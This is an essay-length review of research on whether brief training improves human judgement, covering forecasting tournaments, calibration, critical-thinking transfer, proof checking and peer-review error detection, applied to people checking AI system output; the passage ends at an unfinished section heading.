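The best evidence that brief training can improve judgement for months comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to training or no training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when the training took about 45 minutes. The training taught forecasters to look at how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and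 one stayed open for 418.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it doesn't (0.9² + 0.9²). Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

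*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed forecasts made over all four years by people who worked alone. The table gives their average scores.

| Year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but large for less than an hour's work, and they appeared every year on new questions. The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament year, about nine months after the year's start. The evidence for a lasting benefit goes no further than that, because the team revised the course each year and kept returning forecasters in the same group.

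The trials provide less evidence about feedback. Both trained and untrained forecasters saw their scores, so the experiment compares instruction plus late feedback with late feedback alone. Late feedback alone seems to have helped little. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters did not improve significantly from having taken part in an earlier year. In the third year, untrained returners scored slightly worse than untrained newcomers (0.36 against 0.33). A person who gets a few dozen answers a year, months after the judgement, falls far short of meeting Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

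People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that focused practice helps. That may be right, but people who revise often also use more recent news. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a profile of the best forecasters, found that they treated forecasting as a skill needing deliberate practice. It also found that they were good at inductive reasoning and knew more about politics, so their attitude to practice can't fully explain their accuracy.

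The results do complicate Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. Over a few months, at least, there was something to learn. When Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, they did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had just been lucky. (Working with other good forecasters probably helped too.)

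### Training confidence

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined the effect of the training on 494,552 forecasts from three years of the tournament. Among people working alone, those without training were on average 64.9% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 60.7% of the time. Those with training were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time. Training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points (4.2 using the rounded figures above) to 2.0, mostly by lowering confidence. In teams, it cut overconfidence from 2.8 points to 0.7.

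Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into parts, one for calibration and another for resolution, and found that training improved both. Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, which makes it the closest forecasting measure to a checker's sensitivity. So the trained forecasters didn't just become less confident, the way a suspicious checker flags more outputs without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

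Forecasters were still overconfident when they felt certain. Events they called 100% certain happened only 84% of the time, while those they put at 95% happened 90% of the time. An overseer who approves all the output she feels certain about would do well to check a sample of it first.

Earlier experiments spent much longer training calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 45 minutes of instruction and then 22 one-hour test sessions. Stone and Opel (2000) used six two-hour sessions. Moore and colleagues report that both programmes helped, but that the gains faded and didn't carry over well to other tasks. The gains from the tournament's one-hour online course lasted better, which is odd. The course included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then saw how they had done, and forecasters spent the following months using what they had learned. Either could explain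 the difference, as could the forecasters being volunteers who cared enough about forecasting to spend several hours a week on it.

Telling people about biases works poorly. Chang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, rank it as the cheapest method and the least effective. They report that several studies found better calibration and resolution when people received feedback, and they suspect that lasting improvement also takes practice. In the tournament's final year, the forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events were the most accurate. This is only a correlation, but the habit is easy to carry over to oversight. For example, before reading an AI system's tax calculation, a checker can ask how many of the system's last hundred calculations were wrong.

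### Knowing how well one has done

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing that they are, because they need the same knowledge to produce a right answer and to recognise one. In one of their studies, students took a 20-question logic test and estimated their scores. According to Scientific American, the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 10 and the highest-scoring quarter 17, but both groups thought they had got about 14. The lowest scorers also believed they had beaten 62% of the other students.

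Critics object that statistics alone could produce this pattern. Suppose none of the students had any idea how they had done, and all guessed 14 because it seemed a reasonable score. The bottom quarter would overestimate by four points and the top quarter would underestimate by three, exactly as in the study, even though no student was better at self-assessment than any other. People also commonly rate themselves above average, which would make the weakest students appear to be the worst at judging themselves.

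Kruger and Dunning replied with another experiment. Students took a logic test and rated their performance. Half of them then had a short lesson in solving that kind of problem, and all the students judged which of their original answers were right. The original scores were already fixed, so if the misjudgements were a statistical artefact, the lesson should have made no difference. But the trained students became more accurate about how well or badly they had done.

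This is good evidence that learning to solve a problem helps people find their own mistakes in it. It is weaker evidence that ignorance caused the pattern in the first study, since a lesson can improve self-assessment even if ignorance wasn't the cause. It also doesn't suggest that self-assessment can be trained by itself. The students had learned logic, and logic problems have definite answers that they could now work out and compare with what they had written.

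Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their expertise on each question and found that the ratings had no strong relationship with accuracy or calibration. In the second year, the forecasters rated themselves below average, at 2.44 on a scale where 3 was the middle, but were still overconfident about their forecasts. Asking people whether they feel qualified is therefore a poor way for a company to choose overseers, because the answers reflect temperament more than judgement.

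### Where an overseer's answers come from

Known answers for training can come from tasks that a program can check, from waiting to see what happens, or from errors that a trainer plants on purpose. Ordinary oversight is a poor source of them. If an overseer rejects a sound piece of code, nobody runs it, so she never learns that she was wrong. If she approves a faulty one, she finds out only when something visibly breaks. She will learn of a payroll error by the end of the month, but a security hole may stay hidden for years, and every week without a problem will seem to confirm that she was right.

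The forecasters could cope with late answers because the answers did eventually come, and someone scored the forecasts against them. For some of the hardest AI outputs, such as an argument that a new system is safe to release, there may never be a clear answer, so overseers have to practise on easier outputs and hope that the skill carries over.

Kahneman and Klein give a reason to be wary of that hope. Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may be expert at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People have trouble seeing where their skill ends, because a groundless intuition feels the same as a sound one. An overseer who has scored well on many checkable outputs may therefore be just as confident about outputs that nobody can check, even if her skill doesn't extend to them.

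## How much subject knowledge a checker needs

A course in critical thinking can prepare people to check AI output in any subject only if the ability to judge quality carries over from one subject to another. If it does, a hospital that wants its staff to check an AI system's drug advice could send existing staff on such a course instead of hiring more pharmacists. The course would be much cheaper, and it would also help the same people check the system's rotas and insurance letters.

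The researchers who developed the idea of evaluative judgement doubt that people can check work without deep knowledge of its subject. Drawing on a report for Australia's higher education regulator, Jones argues in *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output* (2026) that people learn to recognise quality and to judge particular works through deep knowledge of a discipline. Jones adds that this makes things awkward for teachers, because students have to judge AI output while they are still acquiring the knowledge they need to judge it.

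The philosopher John McPeck put this view most bluntly in 1981, arguing that all thinking is about something, so it makes no sense to teach critical thinking as a separate subject. His opponents, including the philosopher Harvey Siegel, reply that some errors look the same in every subject. Someone who has learned that one event can follow another without being caused by it can spot the mistake of assuming a cause, whether in a medical report or an analysis of a company's sales.

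Both sides have a point, but a checker needs more than the general skill. A reader with no medical training can notice that a report attributes a symptom to a drug only because the symptom appeared after the patient took it. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so she still doesn't know whether the drug causes the symptom or what to tell the patient.

In *From Understanding to Creation*, Shehu (2026) argues for general training about AI itself. Shehu's course at George Mason University has no prerequisites and takes up to 40 students, mostly from outside science and engineering. They build classifiers, run an experiment on chatbot reasoning, and then make AI tools that they defend before outside evaluators. The experiment teaches them that a fluent explanation may not rest on valid reasoning, which is worth knowing in any subject. The evidence that students improved comes from the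 instructor, who coded their work at four stages of the course. By the end they were designing more sophisticated tools with safeguards, but that doesn't show how many errors they would catch in a legal brief.

### What critical-thinking courses improve

Trials of critical-thinking courses are the largest body of evidence on general training. Most definitions of critical thinking include analysing and evaluating claims, so it overlaps with evaluative judgement. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, pooled 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found an average effect size of 0.341, though results differed greatly between studies.

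The same group published a larger analysis in 2015, and Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) groups its results by type of outcome.

| What the researchers measured | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| General critical-thinking skills | 0.30 | 341 |
| Critical thinking within a subject | 0.57 | 97 |
| Disposition to think critically | 0.23 | 25 |
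| Knowledge of the subject | 0.33 | 140 |

With an effect of 0.30, the average trained student scores higher than about 62% of untrained students, and with an effect of 0.57, higher than about 72%. We would expect this gap if critical thinking were mostly specific to a subject. But the 2015 analysis did not test whether the difference was significant, and the two figures come from different sets of results. A test of reasoning within a subject is also probably closer to what the course taught, which would raise the effect even if students had learned a general skill.

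The courses' effects varied surprisingly little with how they combined general principles and subject matter, and the differences were not significant. The average effect was 0.26 for courses that taught only general principles, 0.29 for those that taught the principles through a subject, 0.23 for those that taught a thought-provoking subject without spelling out any principles, and 0.38 for those that mixed general teaching with subject teaching.

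More recent trials are numerous, but the evidence they add is limited. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* (Schoute and Alexander, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of undergraduates from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 37 reported at least one improvement, but only four clearly assigned students to groups at random. More than half relied entirely on self-reports, which showed an improvement 80% of the time, compared with 65% for tests that made students demonstrate critical thinking. Some of the apparent success probably comes from students feeling that they think more critically after taking a course in it.

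Two studies in the review are more useful because they gave the same students both a general test and a test in their subject. Tiruneh and colleagues (2016) redesigned an introductory physics course, and Bellaera and colleagues (2016) gave politics students probing questions to answer as they read. Both found greater improvement on the subject test. In the physics study, students on the redesigned course reasoned better than the comparison group about electricity and magnetism, but did no better on the general test.

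Across the review, general tests showed improvement about as often as subject tests (64% and 67%), and Schoute and Alexander conclude that they can't settle whether critical thinking transfers. Counting successes is a crude method because it treats a small gain the same as a large one. The direct comparisons are better evidence, but there are only two, and neither involved checking AI output.

Studying a subject for several years may do more for critical thinking than any special course. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Huber and Kuncel (2016) found that students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal degree, and that efforts to improve it across a whole curriculum don't necessarily add anything in the long run. Students also get older during a degree, so the improvement can't all be due to studying their subject.

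### Near and far transfer

Researchers have argued for a century about whether people can use a skill in situations far from the ones they learned it in. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on researchers using "far" to mean different things. They list nine ways the later use of a skill can differ from the original learning. Three concern the content: what kind of skill it is, what change in performance counts as success, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the medium.

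A nurse might learn to find dosing errors in a classroom, working on paper with a partner, after the trainer has told her there are errors to find. A year later she is alone on a ward at night, approving an AI system's doses on a screen between other jobs. The subject is the same, but she has to use the skill in a setting that differs greatly on most other dimensions. A company that tests its trainees in the classroom the next morning will learn little about how they will do on the ward.

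Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence of transfer exists under some conditions, but that nobody has tested critical conditions for many key questions. They also think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. The 0.30 for general critical thinking therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much skill will carry over to an overseer's job.

People may fail to use a skill simply because nothing reminds them of it. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, describes an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Willingham cites. People read about rebels who attack a dictator's fortress by splitting up and converging on it from different directions. They then have to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The same approach works if several weak rays are aimed at the tumour from different directions, but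 readers typically miss the connection unless someone hints that the story might help.

This suggests that some failures of transfer are easy to fix. If a checker knows why trials need control groups but doesn't think to look for one, a note on her screen could remind her. But a reminder won't help her judge whether the control group was suitable if she doesn't know what else affects the disease.

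Subjects expected to train the mind in general have a poor record of doing so. According to KQED, students who took Latin did no better on tests than those who didn't. A 2018 meta-analysis found that learning to program improved reasoning and mathematics, but the gains were much smaller in studies with good control groups. The review *Easier Said Than Taught* finds that teaching critical thinking within a subject works well for similar tasks, but that transfer to unfamiliar situations is still hard to achieve and needs separate practice.

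### What students notice in drafts and AI output

Eaton, Harris and Vearncombe (2025), in *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence*, watched students judge drafts with built-in flaws. The 35 participants had all passed their university's first-year writing course, most 6 to 12 months earlier. All gave interviews, and 33 then spent two hours in small groups, commenting on a draft and planning how to revise it. The draft was for an assignment to analyse a genre of writing, similar to one they had done.

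ChatGPT had written most of one draft, Eaton had written the other, and each group saw one of them. Both drafts jumped between topics without linking them. The deeper problems were that the sources belonged to separate scholarly debates and didn't fit together, and that neither draft related the genre to the community that uses it, a main requirement of the assignment.

The students consistently noticed the poor organisation and suggested clearer topic sentences and a central argument. But only 5 of the 33 saw that the draft failed to meet the main requirement, and only one saw that the sources were incompatible. Their 36 comments about sources were mostly about how to work the quotations into the text. They did about equally badly with the human draft and the AI draft, so the problem wasn't specific to AI text.

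These results fit the view that judgement depends on subject knowledge. A missing topic sentence looks much the same in any essay, but spotting incompatible sources takes some knowledge of the debates they come from. Lack of knowledge can't explain everything, though, because most students never consulted the assignment instructions and rubric that Eaton and colleagues had given each group. A student who doesn't read the instructions will miss an unmet requirement however much she knows about the subject. The students had also practised helping classmates build on their ideas in class, which is poor preparation for judging the quality of ideas.

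The study has no comparison group of students who knew the subject better. Both drafts were faulty, so it can't show how often the students would have objected to sound work. Students in the same group could also discuss the draft, so the 33 judgements were not independent. Eaton now has students mark each claim in a draft as one they know is true, one they could confirm, or one they can't confirm. This should at least show checkers the limits of their knowledge, though the paper doesn't measure whether marking claims this way helps students find more flaws.

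Students may find it easier to judge whether AI output suits their purpose than whether it is correct. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals that 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept of their work with AI. The journals cover 962 exchanges, and in 172 of them the students reported that they had intervened. Of these interventions, 74.4% concerned fitness for purpose, such as a suggestion that was too generic or beyond the scope of the project. Only 16.9% concerned correctness. (Some concerned both, and some neither.)

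The first-year students in Shakiba and Chaffey's study rated 82.2% of the AI responses perfect. Shakiba and Chaffey coded what the students thought was wrong, but did not independently judge whether they were right. Perhaps most of those responses were perfect, or perhaps the students couldn't see what was wrong with them. We can't tell which from the data, because without known answers we can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI output is now mostly correct, or that overseers should concentrate on whether it fits.

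The students may have missed some errors. A student knows her own project better than the AI system does, so she is likely to notice when a suggestion doesn't fit it, but she knows much less about software engineering. Students diagnosed a specific error in only 12 of the 172 interventions and brought in outside evidence, such as documentation, in only 8. But the course was more about requirements and design than programming, so many of the outputs had no clear right answer. Students also had to describe an intervention in the journal only if they had rated the response less than perfect.

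Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, found a similarly wide range of reasons among 44 education students for accepting or adapting a chatbot's suggestions. The reasons fell under eight headings, of which accuracy was only one; others included completeness, practicality and bias. The headings are a useful list of what a checker might consider, but, like the Sydney journals, the study records students' reasons without showing whether they were good ones.

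### Judging proofs

Mathematics gives a clearer test, because an argument either proves a theorem or it doesn't. Annie and John Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge four attempted proofs that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number itself. Only one of the proofs was valid. Another proved the converse, that if a number is a multiple of 3, so is its square. The converse is true and easy to show, but it is a different claim.

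At first, 46% of the students' verdicts were right, about what they would have got by guessing. After the interviewers led them to reconsider the arguments, 81% were right. Eight students are too few for a precise estimate, but nobody taught them more mathematics in between, so they seem to have already known enough to do much better than they did on a first reading.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. But the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid, so even in mathematics a single expert's verdict can't be fully relied on as the correct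 answer.

A short lesson in reading might help students who fail because they read proofs badly, but it won't help those who fail because they don't know enough mathematics. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested such a lesson in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*. Their booklet, which Loughborough University says takes a typical student about 20 minutes, teaches students to question whether they understand each statement in a proof and to relate it to other statements and to what they already know. It also teaches them to tell a real explanation from a paraphrase.

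Students who had used the booklet scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 83% of the untrained ones. In a second experiment, trained students moved their attention around the proof more, as the mathematicians had. In a third, 15 minutes of self-study in a lecture also improved comprehension, and the benefit lasted.

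That is a very large effect for so little teaching, and good evidence that inattentive reading was holding the students back. But they were mathematics students reading proofs at their own level, so they had the knowledge to relate each line to. A reader could also ask why each line of a contract follows, but without knowing contract law would often have no answer. The trials also measured whether students understood proofs, and a student may get better at understanding valid proofs without getting better at rejecting invalid ones.

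### Bounded and unbounded checks

Some checks require much less knowledge than doing the work. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer with little effort, without reconstructing the steps that led to it. Checks without such a shortcut are unbounded, for example, deciding whether a mathematical model suits the situation.

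One of Osano's examples is an eigenvector, a list of numbers that a given matrix only stretches or shrinks. An AI system might report that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, −1). To check this, multiply them:

2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

The result is (1, −1) again, so the matrix leaves this vector unchanged and the AI system's answer is wrong. Finding the eigenvectors from scratch involves solving a quadratic equation and then two sets of linear equations, but the check takes only multiplication and addition.

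People can use bounded checks to confirm results they couldn't have produced, as the sums above show. Osano says this too, but later contradicts it by saying that a student who couldn't construct the eigenvectors can't run this check and will accept the wrong answer. The checker does need the definition of an eigenvector to know which sum to do.

Bounded checks also differ in how much they establish. Multiplying out the matrix shows whether the answer is right. Checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1, another of Osano's examples, only catches impossible answers, so 0.3 will pass even if the true figure is 0.7. A quick test of eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches its eigenvectors, is also limited. For this matrix they must add up to 4, the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. An AI system that reports the right eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but attaches them to the wrong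 vectors will pass this test. An overseer who relies on such checks needs to know which errors they can miss.

For an unbounded check, Osano turns to a fishery. If P is the stock of fish in a lake, a simple model of how it changes is:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H

Here r is the growth rate, K is the largest stock the lake can support and H is the yearly catch. The stock grows fastest at half of K, where it adds rK/4 a year. If K is 10,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, that is 1,000 tonnes a year. An AI system asked for the largest sustainable catch might therefore answer 1,000 tonnes, and anyone who redid the arithmetic would get the same figure.

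But suppose r is really 0.36. The stock can then add at most 900 tonnes a year, so a catch of 1,000 tonnes shrinks it every year until no fish are left. With a catch of 800 tonnes, the stock would settle at about 6,700 tonnes, as long as it never fell below about 3,300. To prefer 800 to 1,000, the checker needs knowledge of fisheries as well as calculus. She has to know that growth rates come from uncertain surveys and that the model leaves out bad years. She may also have to doubt the model itself, since it ignores the age of the fish.

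Osano proposes that people should delegate to AI only the work they can verify, with the limit depending on both the person and the task. This is sensible advice, but the paper is conceptual and contains no data. Osano also asserts that unbounded checks require essentially the same competence as doing the work, and often more. The studies of proofs show that novices check badly, which is compatible with that claim but far from enough to establish it.

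### What proof-checking software leaves to people

Osano counts deciding whether a proof step is valid as an unbounded check, but software can make it bounded. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and what has already been proved. The students in the Seldens' study had to look for gaps and false steps themselves, whereas the program rejects a proof with a gap. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that the theorem holds as stated.

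People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. If an AI system set out to prove that a number is a multiple of 3 whenever its square is, but wrote down the converse by mistake, proof-checking software would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. A person would catch the error only by comparing the formal statement with the original claim and noticing that the "if" and "then" parts were swapped.

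A statement that looks complete can contain larger mistakes. Someone who wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly might state that its output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The statement should also have said that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. A checker can catch this omission by asking what the statement allows the program to return for 3, 1, 2, and finding that it allows an empty list.

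Other discrepancies come from the formal language. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives zero if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient and cause no contradictions, but because of them a formula in Lean can mean something slightly different from the same formula in a textbook. A statement also relies on definitions, which may rely on further definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem says. The person comparing the statement with the original claim therefore needs to understand the subject and be able to read the formal language.

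The specification is usually far shorter than the proof, and reading it instead is worthwhile wherever people can state exactly what they want. Software could verify that a payroll program applies a written formula to every employee, but somebody who knows the employment contracts would still have to decide whether the formula was right.

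## Trained professionals looking for planted errors

Experts can miss errors in work on their own subject. Medical journals depend on qualified researchers and doctors to review their peers' papers. Editors of the BMJ, a general medical journal, planted serious errors in papers to test how many their reviewers would find and whether training would help.

### The BMJ trial

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) started with three published reports of randomised trials. The reports dealt with ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so a reviewer from any specialty could follow them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

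The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. They asked everyone to review the first paper before the training. Those who did received the second paper two or three months after the training, and those who reviewed that one received the third about six months later.

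Before the training, the three groups did about equally well on the first paper, finding 2.58 of its major errors on average. The table gives the results after training.

| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

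The trained reviewers found nearly one more error than the untrained ones in the second paper. In the third paper the gap was about half to two-thirds of an error. It was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the first paper and for multiple comparisons, and they concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more than the trained ones. Some of that may be due to dropout, since the reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

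Most of the trained reviewers had expected to improve (81% of those asked after the workshop and 82% of those who had the self-teaching package). Editors, who rated the reviews without counting planted errors, saw little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on the second paper. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would matter to a journal. By the third paper there was no significant difference.

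All three papers deserved to be rejected, so the trained reviewers were right to reject them more often. But because the trial included no sound papers, we can't tell whether they would also have rejected more good ones. The trial also did not measure how many of the reviewers' complaints were unfounded, so they may have found some of the extra errors because they were more suspicious rather than because their judgement was better.

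### What the reviewers missed

The same team later analysed which individual errors reviewers detected. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial allocated people to treatments, and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. We would expect this if reviewers look for faults they have learned to associate with randomised trials. Any course on appraising these trials will cover randomisation, but people may notice a mistake about context only if they know what other researchers have done.

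Reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to sink the paper. In another BMJ experiment, none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. One of them recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. That seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but an experimenter would count the other five errors as missed.

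But stopping early can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. The reviewers who didn't reject the paper matter more to an overseer, because they would have let the faulty work through.

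### What training is worth

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers ten randomised trials of training for reviewers of papers and grant applications. Its only finding of moderate certainty is that emailing reviewers reminders about reporting checklists makes little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results. It found, with low certainty, that training slightly improves error detection and has little or no effect on how editors and others rate the reviews. The evidence on whether a video course makes grant reviewers agree more is of very low certainty.

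Only one of the ten trials measured error detection. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures match the BMJ trial's third paper, with the workshop and self-taught groups combined. Cochrane's 95% interval for the difference, 0.20 to 0.90 errors, excludes zero, although the trial's own analysis found no significant benefit at that stage. Combining the two trained groups makes the estimate more precise, and Cochrane's comparison does not seem to adjust for the first paper. I would not put much weight on either conclusion. Training most likely had a small benefit that lasted for some months.

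The benefit looks even smaller when measured by the errors missed. An untrained reviewer who finds 2.7 of nine errors misses 70%, while a trained one who finds 3.25 misses 64%. Training would help a reviewer catch about six more of every 100 serious errors, or between two and ten given Cochrane's interval.

Adding a second reviewer might help much more than training the first. If two trained reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, so 41 of the 100 errors would get past them. Two untrained reviewers would miss 49, still fewer than the 64 that one trained reviewer would miss.

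But two reviewers' misses are seldom independent, because some errors are harder to find than others. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. Even if the reviewers never talk to each other, the share of errors that both miss is:

share missed by both = (average of m)² + variance of m

Suppose a trained reviewer misses 40% of the easier half of the errors and 88% of the harder half, which still averages 64%. Two such reviewers would both miss 16% of the easier errors and 77% of the harder ones, or about 47 errors in 100 rather than 41. If everyone finds the same 36 errors and misses the same 64, a second reviewer catches no more errors.

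### When 260 readers miss the same thing

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, show how much readers can overlap in what they miss. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of stem cells for heart failure. A discrepancy was a pair of statements that could not both be true. Nobody had planted the discrepancies. The researchers already knew of 37, and the readers found two more.

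The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale from 1 to 4. If their misses had been independent and all the discrepancies equally hard to spot, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about four in a million.

Readers could spot many of the discrepancies without medical knowledge. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5%. Another recorded a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a change of −29.3. Finding these errors takes only a calculator and the kind of bounded check Osano describes, but the readers seldom made such checks. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables, and many said they had been comparing the patient groups or thinking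 about the conclusions.

Half of the participants were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so a careful, paid checker should do better. But experience alone didn't help much. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

### Novices with a list

If the problem is that people don't run the checks, a checklist might help more than a course. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave one to 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. The online checklist covered eight parts of a trial report, with bullet points specifying what each should contain. The researchers also checked whether the main outcome in the paper was the one the trial had registered. Before starting, they practised on two extracts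 for each part, with an explanation after each one.

Each novice then assessed one manuscript that a journal had already sent to its own reviewers. Experienced researchers supplied the reference verdicts. Some of the reporting in the manuscripts was adequate, so we can calculate false alarm rates and d', which measures how well a checker tells faulty from sound work.

| Fault | Checkers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
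|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Novices with the tool | 86% | 39% | 1.36 |
| Incomplete reporting | Journal's reviewers | 20% | 23% | −0.10 |
| Switched main outcome | Novices with the tool | 61% | 23% | 1.02 |
| Switched main outcome | Journal's reviewers | 11% | 2% | 0.83 |

The novices were far better than the journals' reviewers at spotting incomplete reporting. The reviewers complained slightly more often about complete parts of a report than about incomplete ones, so their complaints didn't help identify what was incomplete. For switched outcomes, much of the improvement in hit rate came from flagging more papers, which makes it less impressive than it looks.

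The comparison is not quite fair to the journals' reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these nine items, and Chauvin and colleagues counted an item as approved if a reviewer didn't mention it. The study also can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the tool, which the novices still had. The practice alone had not made the novices reliable. They judged every extract on trial registration correctly, but only 32% of those on participant flow (how many people entered, left and finished the trial).

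The novices checked whether information was present. This is a much narrower task than the one the BMJ gave its reviewers, because a complete report can still describe a bad trial.

### Teaching raters a shared standard

Employers have long trained people to rate others' performance, and one method, frame-of-reference training, has a good record. The trainer defines each dimension of performance, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour at different levels. Trainees watch a video of someone at work and rate it. The trainer then gives the target score, which a panel of experienced raters has agreed on, and explains why it is right. The session may take 45 minutes.

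Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that this training improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained ones. That estimate came from few studies. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many and confirmed that the method works, though it improves some measures of accuracy more than others. One of the two that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the target scores. Raters can't raise it by scoring everyone more harshly, so the improvement is good evidence of better judgement.

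Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from practice. In an experiment that separated the parts of such a course, repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the effect. The instruction increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy. Training people to observe closely and take notes may also help. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports that this training had an effect of 0.77 on rating accuracy in the 1994 meta-analysis, but adds that few researchers have studied it.

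The results are less encouraging for experts. Many frame-of-reference experiments use undergraduates who have never rated anyone's performance and have more to learn about the standard than a surgeon does. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none before they rated trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. Weitz and colleagues (2014), cited in the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, gave physicians a 90-minute workshop on scoring and discussing four videos. The trained physicians became stricter but no more accurate. Both studies were small, with 21 physicians in the second, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

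### Finding weapons in luggage

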